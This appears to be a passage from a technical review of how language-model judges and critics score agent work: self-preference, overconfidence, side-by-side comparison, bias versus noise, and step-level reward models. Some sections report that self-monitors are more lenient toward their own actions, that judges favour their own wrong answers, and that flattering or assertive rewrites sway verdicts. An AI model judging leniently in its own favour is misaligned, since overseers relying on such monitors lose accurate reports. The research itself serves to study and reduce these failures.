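Models may score their own work too highly because it is familiar. A model tends to assign high probability to its own text, and earlier work cited by Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that judges tend to score predictable text higher. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) lists familiarity among the rival explanations for self-preference and notes that earlier studies lacked direct experimental manipulations. In *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction*, one such manipulation, swapping words for synonyms, made judges worse at recognising their own answers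 and less likely to choose those answers when they were wrong.

That is direct evidence, but the effect is limited. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to a reading-comprehension experiment of this kind, two of the three judges showed no excess preference for their own wrong answers. A model's familiarity with its own writing also cannot explain why it overrates old web passages or another company's code.

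An author's confident account of its work may also raise the critic's score. Kaddour and colleagues describe a task on the web browser qutebrowser where the model estimated a 45% chance of success before seeing any patch, and correctly identified the main risk. After reading a plausible patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. The averages don't support a general effect, though. Reading the patch raised GPT's average estimate by about four points, but lowered Claude's by about three and Gemini's by 22. The reviewers also read code rather than the author's argument that the code was right.

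*Self-attribution bias*, a post about models that monitor their own actions, studies a situation closer to that of a critic in a live run. A monitor checking code for correctness had an AUROC of 0.99 on a fixed set of outputs from elsewhere and 0.89 on outputs the same model had just produced. The surrounding conversation may have persuaded the monitor that the code was correct, but it is also least likely to spot its own live mistakes. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to show a critic the same steps with and without the author's reasoning. The persuasive effect of that reasoning is still mostly conjecture.

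Many people suspect training. Developers reward models for answers that people like, and people may like answers that sound decisive and agreeable. There is good evidence for a narrower claim, which is that ordinary training doesn't teach a model to state its chances accurately. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small agent work through simulated household tasks, text games and online shopping while stating its confidence at each step. Before training, the AUROC of those statements was between 0.46 and 0.58. Hathidara then added a reward for accurate confidence:

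reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, and Y is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. At a point where the true chance of success is 0.30, a stated confidence of 0.30 gets an average reward of 0.79, while 0.85 gets 0.49. With this reward, AUROC rose to between 0.68 and 0.85. On the shopping task, AUROC reached only 0.56 after training without a reward for accurate confidence, but at least 0.82 with each of six different confidence rewards.

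The improvement is less useful for pruning than it looks. In two of the three environments, a formula that used only the step's position and the output's length matched or beat the trained confidence. When Hathidara trained an agent on live tasks, the agent mainly learned to predict which tasks it would fail. It was much less able to tell a promising attempt from one that would fail at the same task, which a critic must do to choose between branches. The idea that rewarding agreeable answers causes inflated scores remains conjecture until someone compares the same model's scores before and after such training.

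Some models may also lack information about their past performance. *RPRA* (Ashley, Le Lan et al., 2026) asked eleven models to predict, before answering, whether a judge would grade their answer "great", "ok" or "bad". The smaller models typically did no better than random guessing. Their predictions improved greatly when the prompt included a report card with their most common grade on each type of question. The report card mostly corrects how high their predictions are overall. A model can become more accurate by repeating its usual grade, but that wouldn't help it tell its good answers from its bad ones.

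The last possible cause is the rating scale. On coarse scales, scores bunch near the top. In the data from Spiliopoulou and colleagues, the average scores between 0.90 and 1.0 came mostly from five-point ratings. Many of those answers were good, so some of the bunching was justified. A finer scale doesn't necessarily spread the scores out. Gemini could give any percentage from 0 to 100, but its estimates before any work began averaged 99%.

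Some evidence suggests that the format of the question still matters. Yu and colleagues found that judges wrongly accepted more passages when they answered yes or no directly than when they graded on four levels and a program converted the grades to yes or no. Ashley and colleagues found that a judge separated models more clearly when it saw all their answers to a question together than when it graded each answer alone. Researchers have tested how format affects bunching, but a coarse scale can't be the whole cause.

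### Does a judge from another family help?

Using a judge from another developer should remove favouritism towards the model that wrote the work, including the higher scores that Spiliopoulou and colleagues found judges give to models from their own family. In the monitoring experiments in *Self-attribution bias*, models were generally more lenient towards their own actions than towards other models' actions. But if most of the score inflation has other causes, the new judge may be just as overconfident as the original.

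Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 25 tasks by having GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro review each other's patches.

| Author of the patches | Judge | Average prediction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT | 74% | 0.55 |
| GPT | Gemini | 91% | 0.55 |
| Gemini | Gemini | 72% | 0.57 |
| Gemini | GPT | 51% | 0.39 |

Using the outside judge lowered the predictions for Gemini's patches by 21 points and raised those for GPT's patches by 17. The ordering did not improve in either case. With so few tasks, the 0.39 could easily be chance, but there is no evidence here that an outside judge spots failures the author misses.

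GPT scored its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, and Gemini scored GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Some of that difference may be fair, since GPT solved 35% of the full set of tasks and Gemini solved 22%. Both judges were overconfident about both sets of patches, so favouritism can't be the main reason for the high scores.

Models from different families can also be overconfident about the same tasks. When the three models in the main experiment predicted success or failure before any work began, they all agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Instructing them to look for problems reduced agreement to 44% of tasks and raised the share of correct agreements to 38%. A similar instruction to reviewers of finished patches lowered average predictions by 13 to 15 points. GPT lowered its scores almost equally for good and bad patches,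 so it ranked them no better than before. Gemini and Claude lowered their scores more for patches that failed, but the differences could be due to chance.

Another option is to have judges reason more before giving a verdict, but the evidence conflicts. Chen and colleagues found that this made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. Using a stricter control, Roytburg and colleagues found that the benefit was inconsistent, and Qwen judges seemed to favour their own answers more.

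The better reason to choose a different model is that it can do the part of the task the agent gets wrong. A critic from another family that also confuses the painter with the architect will make the same bad decision, while a stronger model from the same family might catch the mistake. Changing the judge also requires a new stopping threshold. For the same GPT patches, a threshold of 80% would have passed the average score Gemini gave but failed the average GPT gave.

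## Is it more reliable to compare candidates side by side?

A developer who can't get a better judge can have the existing one compare candidates in a single prompt instead of scoring each separately. This usually ranks a model's attempts at a problem more accurately, but it can be less accurate when a candidate's style leads the judge to overrate it.

### What a shared prompt cancels

Suppose a judge scores two candidates, a and b, and each score contains some random error. The error in the difference between the scores depends on whether those errors are related:

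Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2Cov(a, b)

The variance, Var, is the square of the typical error. The covariance, Cov, is positive when the two errors tend to have the same sign. Errors from separate calls are roughly independent, so the covariance is about zero and the variances add. When both candidates are in one prompt, a judge that happens to read the question strictly will probably mark both down, and subtracting one score from the other removes the part of the error they share.

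Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models score the same answers 50 times and found a typical error of about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, or a variance of 0.36. The example below uses that variance and two made-up numbers, a true advantage of 0.5 points for a and a correlation of 0.75 between errors in a shared prompt.

| | Separate calls | One prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the difference | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 | 0.72 − 0.54 = 0.18 |
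| Typical error of the difference | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Chance of ranking b above a | 28% | 12% |
| The same chance if b gets 0.8 extra points for length | 64% | 76% |

The last row shows an error that doesn't cancel. If the judge is biased toward long answers and only b is long, b comes out 0.3 points ahead on average. Removing noise then makes the judge choose the wrong candidate more consistently. A bias toward confident phrasing or neat formatting has the same effect. Comparison also introduces a bias toward whichever candidate comes first or last, which separate scoring can't have.

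The formula can overstate the benefit of side-by-side comparison, because some errors also cancel when answers are scored in separate calls. If a judge is always generous on a certain question, every answer to it gets the same bonus, which disappears when one score is subtracted from another. Scoring the answers in one prompt therefore only helps with errors that change from call to call. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores was between questions, not between answers to the same question.

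Those errors can still be large. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), judge models rated written advice on two traits, either separately or against a human-written reference. To reach a reliability of 0.8, separate scores would need about seven calls per candidate, while comparisons would need 1.6. But reliability here means agreement between two judge models, so a shared bias toward long answers would count as reliable.

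### Breaking ties

Comparison also helps because separate scores often tie. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming problem for which a small Qwen model wrote 16 solutions, four of them correct. The model then gave 12 of the 16 a score of 10 out of 10, and the system picked a program that was too slow for large inputs. When the same model compared solutions in pairs, it picked a working solution with a faster algorithm.

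Across their benchmarks, pairwise comparison generally picked better solutions. When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among eight patches for real software issues, its choices resolved 33.3% of the issues when it compared patches and 28.3% when it scored them separately. Taking the first patch resolved 26.3%. The model saw only the issue and the patches, and did not run any code. Comparison can use more calls than separate scoring, but it also did better at equal budgets. With 64 calls in total, a Qwen model reached about 45% on programming tasks by comparing and 33% by scoring separately.

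Landesberg measured the effect of ties using 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers with reference scores for quality. GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 59.8% of pairs when it scored them separately, but declared a tie in only 3.9% when it compared them side by side. Comparison often detected differences that separate scoring missed. It picked the better answer in 78.5% of the pairs where the separate scores tied but the reference scores did not.

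The advantage disappeared in a stricter test, in which Landesberg compared every pair of candidates and accounted for the tokens used. Four candidates need only four separate scores but form six pairs, and comparison did worse than separate scoring with GPT-4.1-mini and in a small trial with GPT-5. Comparison can work better for each pair but still do worse than separate scoring when both use the same number of tokens.

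Ties can also be broken without comparing candidates, by averaging all the scores a model could give, weighted by the probability it assigns to each. If 8 has a probability of 60% and 9 has 40%, the result is 8.4. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B's separate scores from 72.2% to 79.3% on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers. Llama's best result from comparison was 76.8%. GPT-4o did better with comparison, at 90.5% against 88.0% with separate scores. Wang and colleagues suggest that only a fairly capable judge can make good use of a second answer in its prompt.

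### Errors that more computation can't remove

If a judge's errors were all random, a developer could remove them by asking again and averaging. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, tested how far this works when a model judges its own solutions. They take a correct solution and an incorrect one and call p the probability that the incorrect one scores at least as high. They then split p into two parts:

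p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first part, the squared bias, measures consistent error, and the second, the variance, measures how much the order changes between repeats. The invented example below shows why the split is useful. In pair A the correct solution has the higher average score, and in pair B the incorrect one does.

| | p | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A, scored once | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
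| Pair A, average of very many scores | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Pair B, scored once | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Pair B, average of very many scores | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Repeating the comparison removes the error on pair A but increases it on pair B. The average error across both pairs falls from 0.60 to 0.50, and all of the remaining error is bias.

Their own method, SCORPIO, shuffles the candidates into random groups of four and has the model rate all four from 1 to 10 in one prompt. It then reshuffles, repeats, and averages each candidate's ratings. With 128 candidates, one round takes 32 calls instead of the 128 needed to score each candidate separately, although each call is longer. Reshuffling also moves candidates between positions, so a preference for the first position should mostly average out.

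Buvanesh and colleagues tested comparing candidates in random groups against two alternatives: repeated separate scoring, and Singh and colleagues' tournament, which compares pairs of candidates with similar scores. They used Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B on contest mathematics, logic puzzles and programming. On mathematics and puzzles, random groups were 2 to 7 percentage points more accurate than the better alternative, and matched its best accuracy with 17 to 41% less compute. On programming, all three methods were similarly accurate.

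One mathematics problem shows how scoring solutions in a group can help. It asks for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers, and the correct answer is 1/576. Of the 128 solutions, 45 gave that answer and 67 gave 576, the result of assuming that each number was greater than 1. One of these wrong solutions averaged 9.95 out of 10 when the model scored it alone 20 times, but 2.60 when the model scored it in random groups of four.

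Cancelling noise can't explain this, because an average of 9.95 leaves almost no noise to cancel. The other solutions gave the judge new information. Nearly three in four random groups would put this solution beside at least one correct one. Once the judge saw 1/576 as a rival answer, it could check whether the numbers had to be greater than 1, and it did so in the reasoning the researchers quote. In their tests, scoring solutions separately produced more bias than scoring them together. Larger groups weren't always better, though. On programming, groups of eight had more bias than smaller groups.

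The two teams disagree about how to choose the pairs. Singh and colleagues found that comparing candidates with similar scores gave 76.3% accuracy on one programming benchmark, against 72.5% for random pairs. Buvanesh and colleagues used the same benchmark and model, and found that random pairs gave equal or lower ranking error at high budgets. Similarly scored pairs are harder to judge, so the verdicts on them vary more, although those verdicts were less biased on programming. Singh's team used 16 candidates and Buvanesh's used 128, and they combined the ratings differently. These differences may explain the disagreement.

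Even with random groups, accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 points below pass@128, the share of problems where at least one of 128 attempts is correct. A perfect judge would reach pass@128 because it would always find a correct attempt. Between 10 and 20 rounds of scoring, the variance fell by 19 to 28% while the squared bias changed by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66 to 87% of the ranking error, so repeated scoring soon stops helping. Buvanesh and colleagues extrapolate that bias would make up 91 to 99% of the error with unlimited rounds.

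A much stronger model had the same problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro made eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents working at a command line, and then compared summaries of the attempts. Its accuracy levelled off about 9 points below pass@8, though some of that gap may come from details missing from the summaries rather than from poor judgement. Better selection would still be valuable for newer models. On Terminal-Bench 4, making five attempts instead of one would raise GPT-6 Astra's success rate by 13.0 points and Claude Fable 5.1's by 20.9 points if a successful attempt could always be identified.

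Changing the judge reduced the bias in an early experiment. When Qwen3.5-4B wrote the solutions, using GPT-OSS-20B's ratings instead of its own raised the accuracy of the chosen answer from 67.6% to 75.0% on mathematics and from 57.0% to 71.6% on programming. A larger Qwen model also helped, so the benefit doesn't depend on using a different model family. Gemma-4-E4B had about the same bias as the original judge on programming, but the two disagreed on 13.9% of pairs, and each was right in about half of those cases. Combining judges that make different mistakes might therefore help even if none is stronger than the others.

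### Choosing which partial solutions to continue

Buvanesh and colleagues also used random groups to prune unfinished solutions. The model starts up to 128 solutions and pauses after every 2,048 tokens. It then compares four partial solutions at a time, taking into account the remaining token budget, and estimates the value of each, meaning how likely it is to reach a correct answer. The system averages three rounds of ratings and drops the lowest quarter. After four rounds of pruning, 41 of 128 solutions would remain if none had finished early. The model completes the remaining solutions, then compares the finished ones to choose an answer.

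The researchers compared this with two other pruning methods. ThinkPRM is a small trained judge that scores each partial solution separately. DeepConf uses the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, so it needs no judge. On programming problems, random groups beat the better of the two methods by 10 percentage points with GPT-OSS-20B and by 12 with Qwen3.5-4B. On mathematics problems from AIME 2024, which the models already handled well, DeepConf did about as well as random groups.

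These results show that the whole system works, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from comparison. ThinkPRM is a different model, trained on mathematics, which probably explains its poor results on programming, and the systems chose their final answers differently. A fairer test would have the same model score partial solutions separately and prune on the same schedule. The effect of repetition is easier to isolate. Going from one round of ratings to three raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points.

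Comparison also helped when a model merged old solutions into new ones. Without a judge, starting with 128 solutions instead of 8 lowered final accuracy on programming by 6 points. On one problem, a few solutions called unavailable tools, and repeated merging spread this mistake from 5.8% of the pool to 40%. Keeping only the better-rated half after each round almost eliminated the mistake, and accuracy on that problem rose from 40% to 87%.

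### When style sways the verdict

The solutions in these experiments came from models trying to solve a problem. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, studied what happens when one answer has a more appealing style. They had a judge choose between pairs of answers to general questions. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, under instructions not to change facts or correct mistakes.

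The four judges, Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, changed their preference in about 35% of cases when they compared the answers side by side and in about 9% when they scored them separately. The judges saw each pair in both orders, so position is unlikely to explain the gap. In another test, the two answers in each pair followed the same formatting instructions equally well and differed only in style, so they should have tied. Separate scores tied on 85 to 93% of these pairs. When they compared the answers, the judges declared a tie on only 2 to 7%, although the prompt allowed ties.

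A low flip rate could just mean that separate scores are insensitive, since a judge that gives every answer a 6 never changes its verdict. To test this, the researchers paired an answer that followed all the formatting instructions with one that broke some of them. At first, side-by-side comparison and separate scoring both usually identified the better answer. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, comparison became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions, while separate scoring stayed about as accurate.

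*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) found a similar contrast using human verdicts. Each deceptive pair has one answer that follows the instruction and a more polished one that doesn't. The ordinary pairs are models' answers to general questions. The table shows how often each judge agreed with people.

| Judge | Deceptive pairs, scored separately | Deceptive pairs, compared | Ordinary pairs, scored separately | Ordinary pairs, compared |
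|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Guessing would get half of the deceptive pairs right, so GPT-3.5's 36.1% is a consistent error that repeating the comparison would make worse. The loss of accuracy was much smaller for GPT-4o. The results on the ordinary pairs may understate how well separate scoring works, because the researchers used whole-number scores there, which tie easily. On the deceptive pairs, they averaged the possible scores, weighted by probability.

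The judges often noticed the flaw and chose the flawed answer anyway. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations behind 100 wrong verdicts and found that 64 accurately described what was wrong with the worse answer. They therefore had the judge assess each answer alone in writing before comparing the two. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on deceptive pairs rose from 68.0 to 78.1%, matching its accuracy when it scored answers separately, but its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 67.2 to 64.1%. This method requires more calls, although a system can save each assessment and reuse it when the same candidate comes up again.

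### Verdicts that flip or go round in circles

Repeating the same comparison can also produce different verdicts. Yagubyan asked two OpenAI models to compare the same pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common one. The disagreement was concentrated in a minority of tasks, with a median rate of only 4 to 6% but rates above 20% on 28% of tasks. Taking the majority of 11 verdicts was enough, on average, to match the 50-verdict result 95% of the time, but on the least stable tasks even 50 verdicts weren't enough.

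These figures probably overstate the problem for an agent choosing between good and bad work. Yagubyan chose closely matched answers, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so many of the flips may not matter. The order of the answers also changed between repeats, so a preference for one position would produce flips. GPT-4o mini favoured the answer labelled A in 21 of 29 tasks, but Yagubyan notes that the model had also written those answers, so self-preference could be part of the reason.

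The usual remedy for position effects is to show each pair in both orders. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a method that needs fewer comparisons. It arranges the candidates in a random ring and compares neighbours, so that each candidate comes first once and second once. Balancing positions stops a candidate from gaining an overall advantage from its place in the prompt, but it doesn't make individual verdicts more accurate.

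A judge may also prefer a to b and b to c, but c to a. The winner of a knockout tournament then depends on which pair meets first. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) looked for inconsistent preferences in sets of answers to the same question. With GPT-4o as the judge, 11.7% of sets of four and 24.3% of sets of five contained at least one. In most cases, the judge called a equal to b and b equal to c but not a equal to c, which is inconsistent but not circular. Ties were common because the researchers recorded a tie whenever the judge's verdict changed with the order of the answers. When they instead added up the judge's probabilities from both orders, the rates fell to 2.8% and 6.0%.

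They also found that GPT-4o's scores on a five-point scale disagreed with its comparisons for 28.0% of pairs. These include pairs that got equal scores but had a winner in the comparison, so much of the disagreement may come from the coarse scale. Using a 100-point scale and averaging the scores over the judge's probabilities reduced the disagreement to 22.6%.

Larger groups have a related weakness. Tripathi and colleagues had Llama 3 models rank three answers and then replaced one of them, and the order of the other two reversed in 7 to 17% of cases. A candidate's rating in a group of four therefore depends partly on the other three, which is a good reason to reshuffle the groups. A fixed pruning threshold is also risky, since a solution could fall below it only because it was grouped with stronger ones.

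Developers can use inconsistency to decide how far to trust each judge. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues) combines several judges and estimates each one's reliability from the comparisons alone, without human labels. This method beat simple averaging, and it tended to give more weight to judges that less often preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a judge that always chose the longer answer would never contradict itself.

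### Which format suits which work

Whether a task has checkable answers only partly explains when comparison works better than separate scoring. Much of the evidence does favor comparison for checkable problems. On a mathematics problem, a rival answer gives the judge something specific to check, while two pieces of advice may differ most visibly in tone. But comparison also did better on the ordinary open-ended answers that Jeong and colleagues tested, and it did worse on the formatting task that Tripathi and colleagues designed, even though a simple program can check whether an answer follows the format.

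How the candidates were produced seems to matter more. When one model makes several attempts at the same problem, they tend to be similar in style, so a judge's bias toward length or confidence affects them all about equally and mostly cancels. The adversarial tests give the appealing style only to the worse answer, so the bias no longer cancels. Neither study tested judges as strong as the best models of 2026, and GPT-4o lost only two points, which suggests that the effect may now be smaller.

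Comparing candidates in random groups is a sensible default when an agent is choosing among its own calculations or code edits. Web research is riskier because other people wrote the pages, often to attract readers. If one search about a lighthouse returns a plain parish record and another returns a polished travel article that names the wrong architect, the critic may favour the article when it compares them side by side. It would be safer for the critic to assess each result alone before comparing them. This would also be safer if developers trained the agent on the critic's scores, since the agent may have learned to write in the style the critic prefers.

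## Can a judge pick out the steps that made a difference?

A side-by-side comparison can pick the better of two searches without showing whether either one helped. To judge that, a model has to estimate how much a step changed the chance of success. Du and colleagues tested this most directly. They had already run rollouts from every step of their mathematics solutions, so they could check a judge's estimates against the measured changes in success rate.

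### One change score or two estimates?

The judges were four Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, all of which reasoned before answering. Each judge used both approaches described earlier, scoring the change directly and making separate estimates for a program to subtract. Du and colleagues then ranked the steps by the size of their scores and measured how well each ranking identified the consequential steps, which made up about 2% of the total.

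Subtracted estimates had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.018 to 0.027 at every judge size, no better than the roughly 0.02 expected from guessing. For direct change scores, the area rose with judge size, from 0.021 for the smallest judge to 0.065 for Qwen3.6-27B, the newest of the four. On a separate set of problems from AMC 23, another American school contest, it rose from 0.027 to 0.080. The best judge was about three times better than guessing but far below the noise ceiling of about 0.6.

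Simple arithmetic explains part of the gap between the two methods. Suppose a solution has 100 steps, two of which change the odds by 0.30 while the rest change nothing, and a judge's estimates are typically off by 0.15.

| | Direct change score | Two estimates, subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the change | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Harmless steps that seem to change the odds by 0.30 or more | 4 or 5 | about 15 |
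| Consequential steps that reach 0.30 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 18% | about 6% |

Because nearly all steps are harmless, a modest increase in error produces a flood of false alarms.

This can't be the whole explanation, since a larger judge should make smaller errors and its subtracted estimates should improve too. The prompts also differed. Besides the reminder that most steps are routine, the direct judge's prompt included an instruction to consider how likely the final answer was before and after the step. In effect, that judge made both estimates in one pass, so a mistaken view of the problem would affect both and partly cancel. The other judge made each estimate in a separate call, without that instruction. It could also see how the solution ended, and may have rated that ending as likely all the way through. The experiment is good evidence for asking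 about the change directly, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the extra instructions.

### An easier test than a live critic faces

Du and colleagues gave every judge the full response and the correct answer. A critic steering an agent has neither. It has to judge the lighthouse agent's third search without knowing the architect's birthplace or whether the agent will later notice that the biography it found is about a painter. The scores above therefore probably overstate what the same models could do in a live run.

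The test also did not check whether the judge got the direction of a step's effect right. A step counted as consequential if it raised or lowered the odds enough, and the ranking used only the size of the judge's score. A judge that found the right step but mistook harm for help would have scored just as well, although an agent acting on that score would do the opposite of what it should.

The main target was also movement towards the model's own final answer. When Du and colleagues used labels for movement towards the correct answer, only Qwen3.6-27B with direct scoring beat chance on the main test set, scoring 0.013 against 0.005 for chance. This test was unfair to the judges in one respect, because the prompt still described the model's own final answer. The same judge did better on AMC 23, scoring between 0.042 and 0.048, about as well as some judges the researchers had trained for the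 task.

None of the judges was a frontier model. Since direct scores tripled between the smallest judge and the best one, a much stronger model might do considerably better. Two related experiments used larger or newer judges, and their results disagree. One of them, *C2-Faith* (2026), deleted some of the middle steps from chains of reasoning and had GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini rate what remained. All three gave the incomplete chains too much credit. A judge that misses the absence of a step is unlikely to identify what that step contributed.

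*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) is more encouraging. Its judges, which included GPT-6 Luna, rated explanations of why someone's request had failed. Their ratings of whether the stated reasons were correct barely separated useful explanations from useless ones (AUROC 0.56 to 0.62). Asked instead whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna reached 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B reached 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67. So some recent models can judge what would change an outcome, even when their verdicts on correctness are poor. But this task is easier than judging whether a reasoning step made a difference, because the judge can work out the answer from the case in front of it, whereas the effect of a step depends on what a particular model would have written next.

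### Training on measured values

If prompting isn't enough, a developer can train the judge to score steps, which makes it a process reward model. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI trained one on human labels and found that it was better at choosing among complete solutions than a judge trained only on final answers. Later that year, a method called Math-Shepherd replaced the human labels with rollouts.

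Du and colleagues trained judges of this second kind from the same four Qwen models. Each judge learned to predict the value after every step, and a program then took the difference between neighbouring predictions. The results depended heavily on whether the solution reached the right answer.

| Main test set | Solutions that ended wrong | Solutions that ended right |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.28 to 0.30 | 0.065 to 0.10 |
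| Noise ceiling for that area | about 0.6 | 0.51 to 0.64 |
| Precision among the top 0.5% of steps | 55 to 60% | 8 to 16% |

If these judges picked five steps out of every thousand, about three of the five would be consequential in failed solutions, but usually at most one would be in successful solutions. When the judges had to pick the top 2% of steps, their precision fell to about half of the highest precision possible, even in failed solutions.

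Du and colleagues suggest that part of the difference may be spurious. The consequential steps in failed solutions are often those where the model states its final answer, which are easy to recognise. With thinking off, about half of the models' wrong answers arrived suddenly, meaning a single step accounted for at least half of the rise in that answer's probability. The trained judges could also see the correct answer, so they could look for the point in a failed solution where the model first committed to a different one.

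A successful solution has no such mismatch. With thinking off, its steps most likely to make a difference are those where the model expresses doubt or checks its work. But the steps that help can read much like those that don't, as with the two self-checks in the geometry solution.

Another possibility is that the text doesn't contain the information needed to identify these steps. Du and colleagues point out that larger trained judges did little better than small ones on successful solutions. But the smallest judge may have had an advantage in reading the solutions, because it started from the same 1.7-billion-parameter model that wrote them.

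When the researchers trained and tested judges on movement towards the correct answer, the gap between failed and successful solutions disappeared or reversed after adjusting for how rare consequential steps were in each group. Scores also rose with judge size, from 0.028 to 0.092, so the text holds some information about correctness that small judges miss. But 0.092 is still far below the ceiling of 0.60, and these are the scores that matter to a developer who wants right answers. Judges seem to have scored highly on failed solutions largely because they noticed when a model settled on an answer.

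Training also reversed the earlier result about subtraction. Du and colleagues trained some judges to predict the change itself. These judges did almost as well as judges trained to predict values when scoring movement towards the model's own answer, but much worse when scoring correctness. There they scored 0.006, compared with 0.028 to 0.058 for value-trained judges of the same sizes.

Noise in the labels probably explains why. With 50 rollouts per prefix and a success rate near 50%, a measured value has a typical error of 0.07 and a measured change has a typical error of 0.10. Values range widely between 0 and 1, so a model can still learn from them despite the error, but most true changes are close to zero, so their labels are mostly noise. A trained judge also predicts values without sampling text, which removes one source of random error from the subtraction. An untrained model should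 therefore estimate the change in one call, while a model in training should first learn to predict values, which a program can then subtract.

### Rejecting a step before it does damage

Xiong and colleagues' method, Self-Step Rejection, trains a model to decide whether to keep the step it has just written or discard it and try again from the same prefix, without estimating the size of the change. The decision comes from a small set of extra weights, called a gate, which is active only while the model scores a step, so the model writes exactly as it did before. When scoring, the model has only the problem, the prefix and the new step, as a live critic would.

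The first of three training stages produces labels. The researchers estimate the model's chance of solving the problem from scratch and set a barrier 30% below it. If the model starts at 0.80, the barrier is 0.80 × 0.7 = 0.56. They then follow an attempt until its value falls to the barrier or below. Steps that leave the value more than one standard error above the barrier get the label "accept", and the first step that leaves it more than one standard error below gets "reject". One standard error is a loose standard. Steps after the rejected one get no label, because their low values may only reflect the earlier mistake. The procedure uses 8 rollouts per prefix and adds more, up to 16, when the result is unclear.

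In the lighthouse question, the agent's chance of success starts at 0.30, so the barrier is 0.21. The misleading search lowers that chance from 0.60 to 0.25, which is still above the barrier, so with enough rollouts the rule would label the search "accept". The labels identify steps that leave the chance of success well below where it began, but they can miss steps that undo progress made along the way. This matters less on problems that the model can usually solve, since it has little progress to lose.

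In the second stage, the gate learns from pairs of steps that share a prefix. The researchers sample several candidates near the point where the value crossed the barrier, then pair an accepted one with a rejected one. If z is the gate's score for a step, the penalty for each pair is:

log(1 + exp(−(z for the accepted step − z for the rejected step)))

The penalty is 0.31 when the accepted step scores one point higher than the other step and 1.31 when it scores one point lower. Since both steps follow the same text, the gate can't reduce this penalty by learning which problems are hard or how far an attempt has gone.

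The third stage trains the gate further, using final answers. The model makes eight complete attempts at a problem while the gate accepts and rejects steps with some randomness. If two of the eight succeed, training makes every decision in those two attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and every decision in the other six less likely, with a weight of 0.25. This stage rewards whatever pattern of decisions leads to right answers, so it could fill some gaps left by the labels.

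When the model solves a new problem, it writes up to 2,048 tokens at a time. The gate rejects about one candidate in five. The system allows eight attempts at any point and twelve rejections per problem. If all eight attempts fail, it keeps the highest-scoring one. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of contest mathematics problems, with token use relative to a single attempt in brackets.

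| Model | Single attempt | Random rejection | Self-Step Rejection | Majority vote of eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 54.5% | 54.5% (1.14×) | 64.6% (1.21×) | 62.4% (8.11×) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25.1% | 20.9% (1.26×) | 30.5% (1.40×) | 30.2% (8.06×) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56.7% | 60.3% (1.14×) | 66.8% (1.28×) | 70.6% (7.34×) |

The gains of 5.4 to 10.1 points required 21 to 40% more tokens. Random rejection raised gpt-oss-20b's average by 3.6 points, but the comparison with it shows that trying again doesn't explain most of the improvement. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since three of the five sets have only about 30 problems each. Xiong and colleagues also tested LATTS, an earlier method that rejects steps using a separate judge, and its accuracy stayed within two points of that of a single attempt for all three models.

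They then removed parts of the training for Qwen3-14B. Average accuracy fell by 6.1 points without the same-prefix pairs and by 4.6 without the third stage. Labelling every step below the barrier as bad lowered accuracy by 7.5 points and raised token use to 1.62 times that of a single attempt, presumably because the gate kept rejecting reasonable steps that followed a bad one.

In one example, the gate rejected two very different candidates while Qwen3-14B worked on a counting problem about filling a grid with numbers. The first added a rule that wasn't in the problem. The second recast the problem as one of matching rows to numbers but never arrived at the count. A judge looking only for false statements might have accepted the second. One example can't show how often this happens, but a judge of progress needs to distinguish steps that advance the solution from steps that merely contain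 no false statements.

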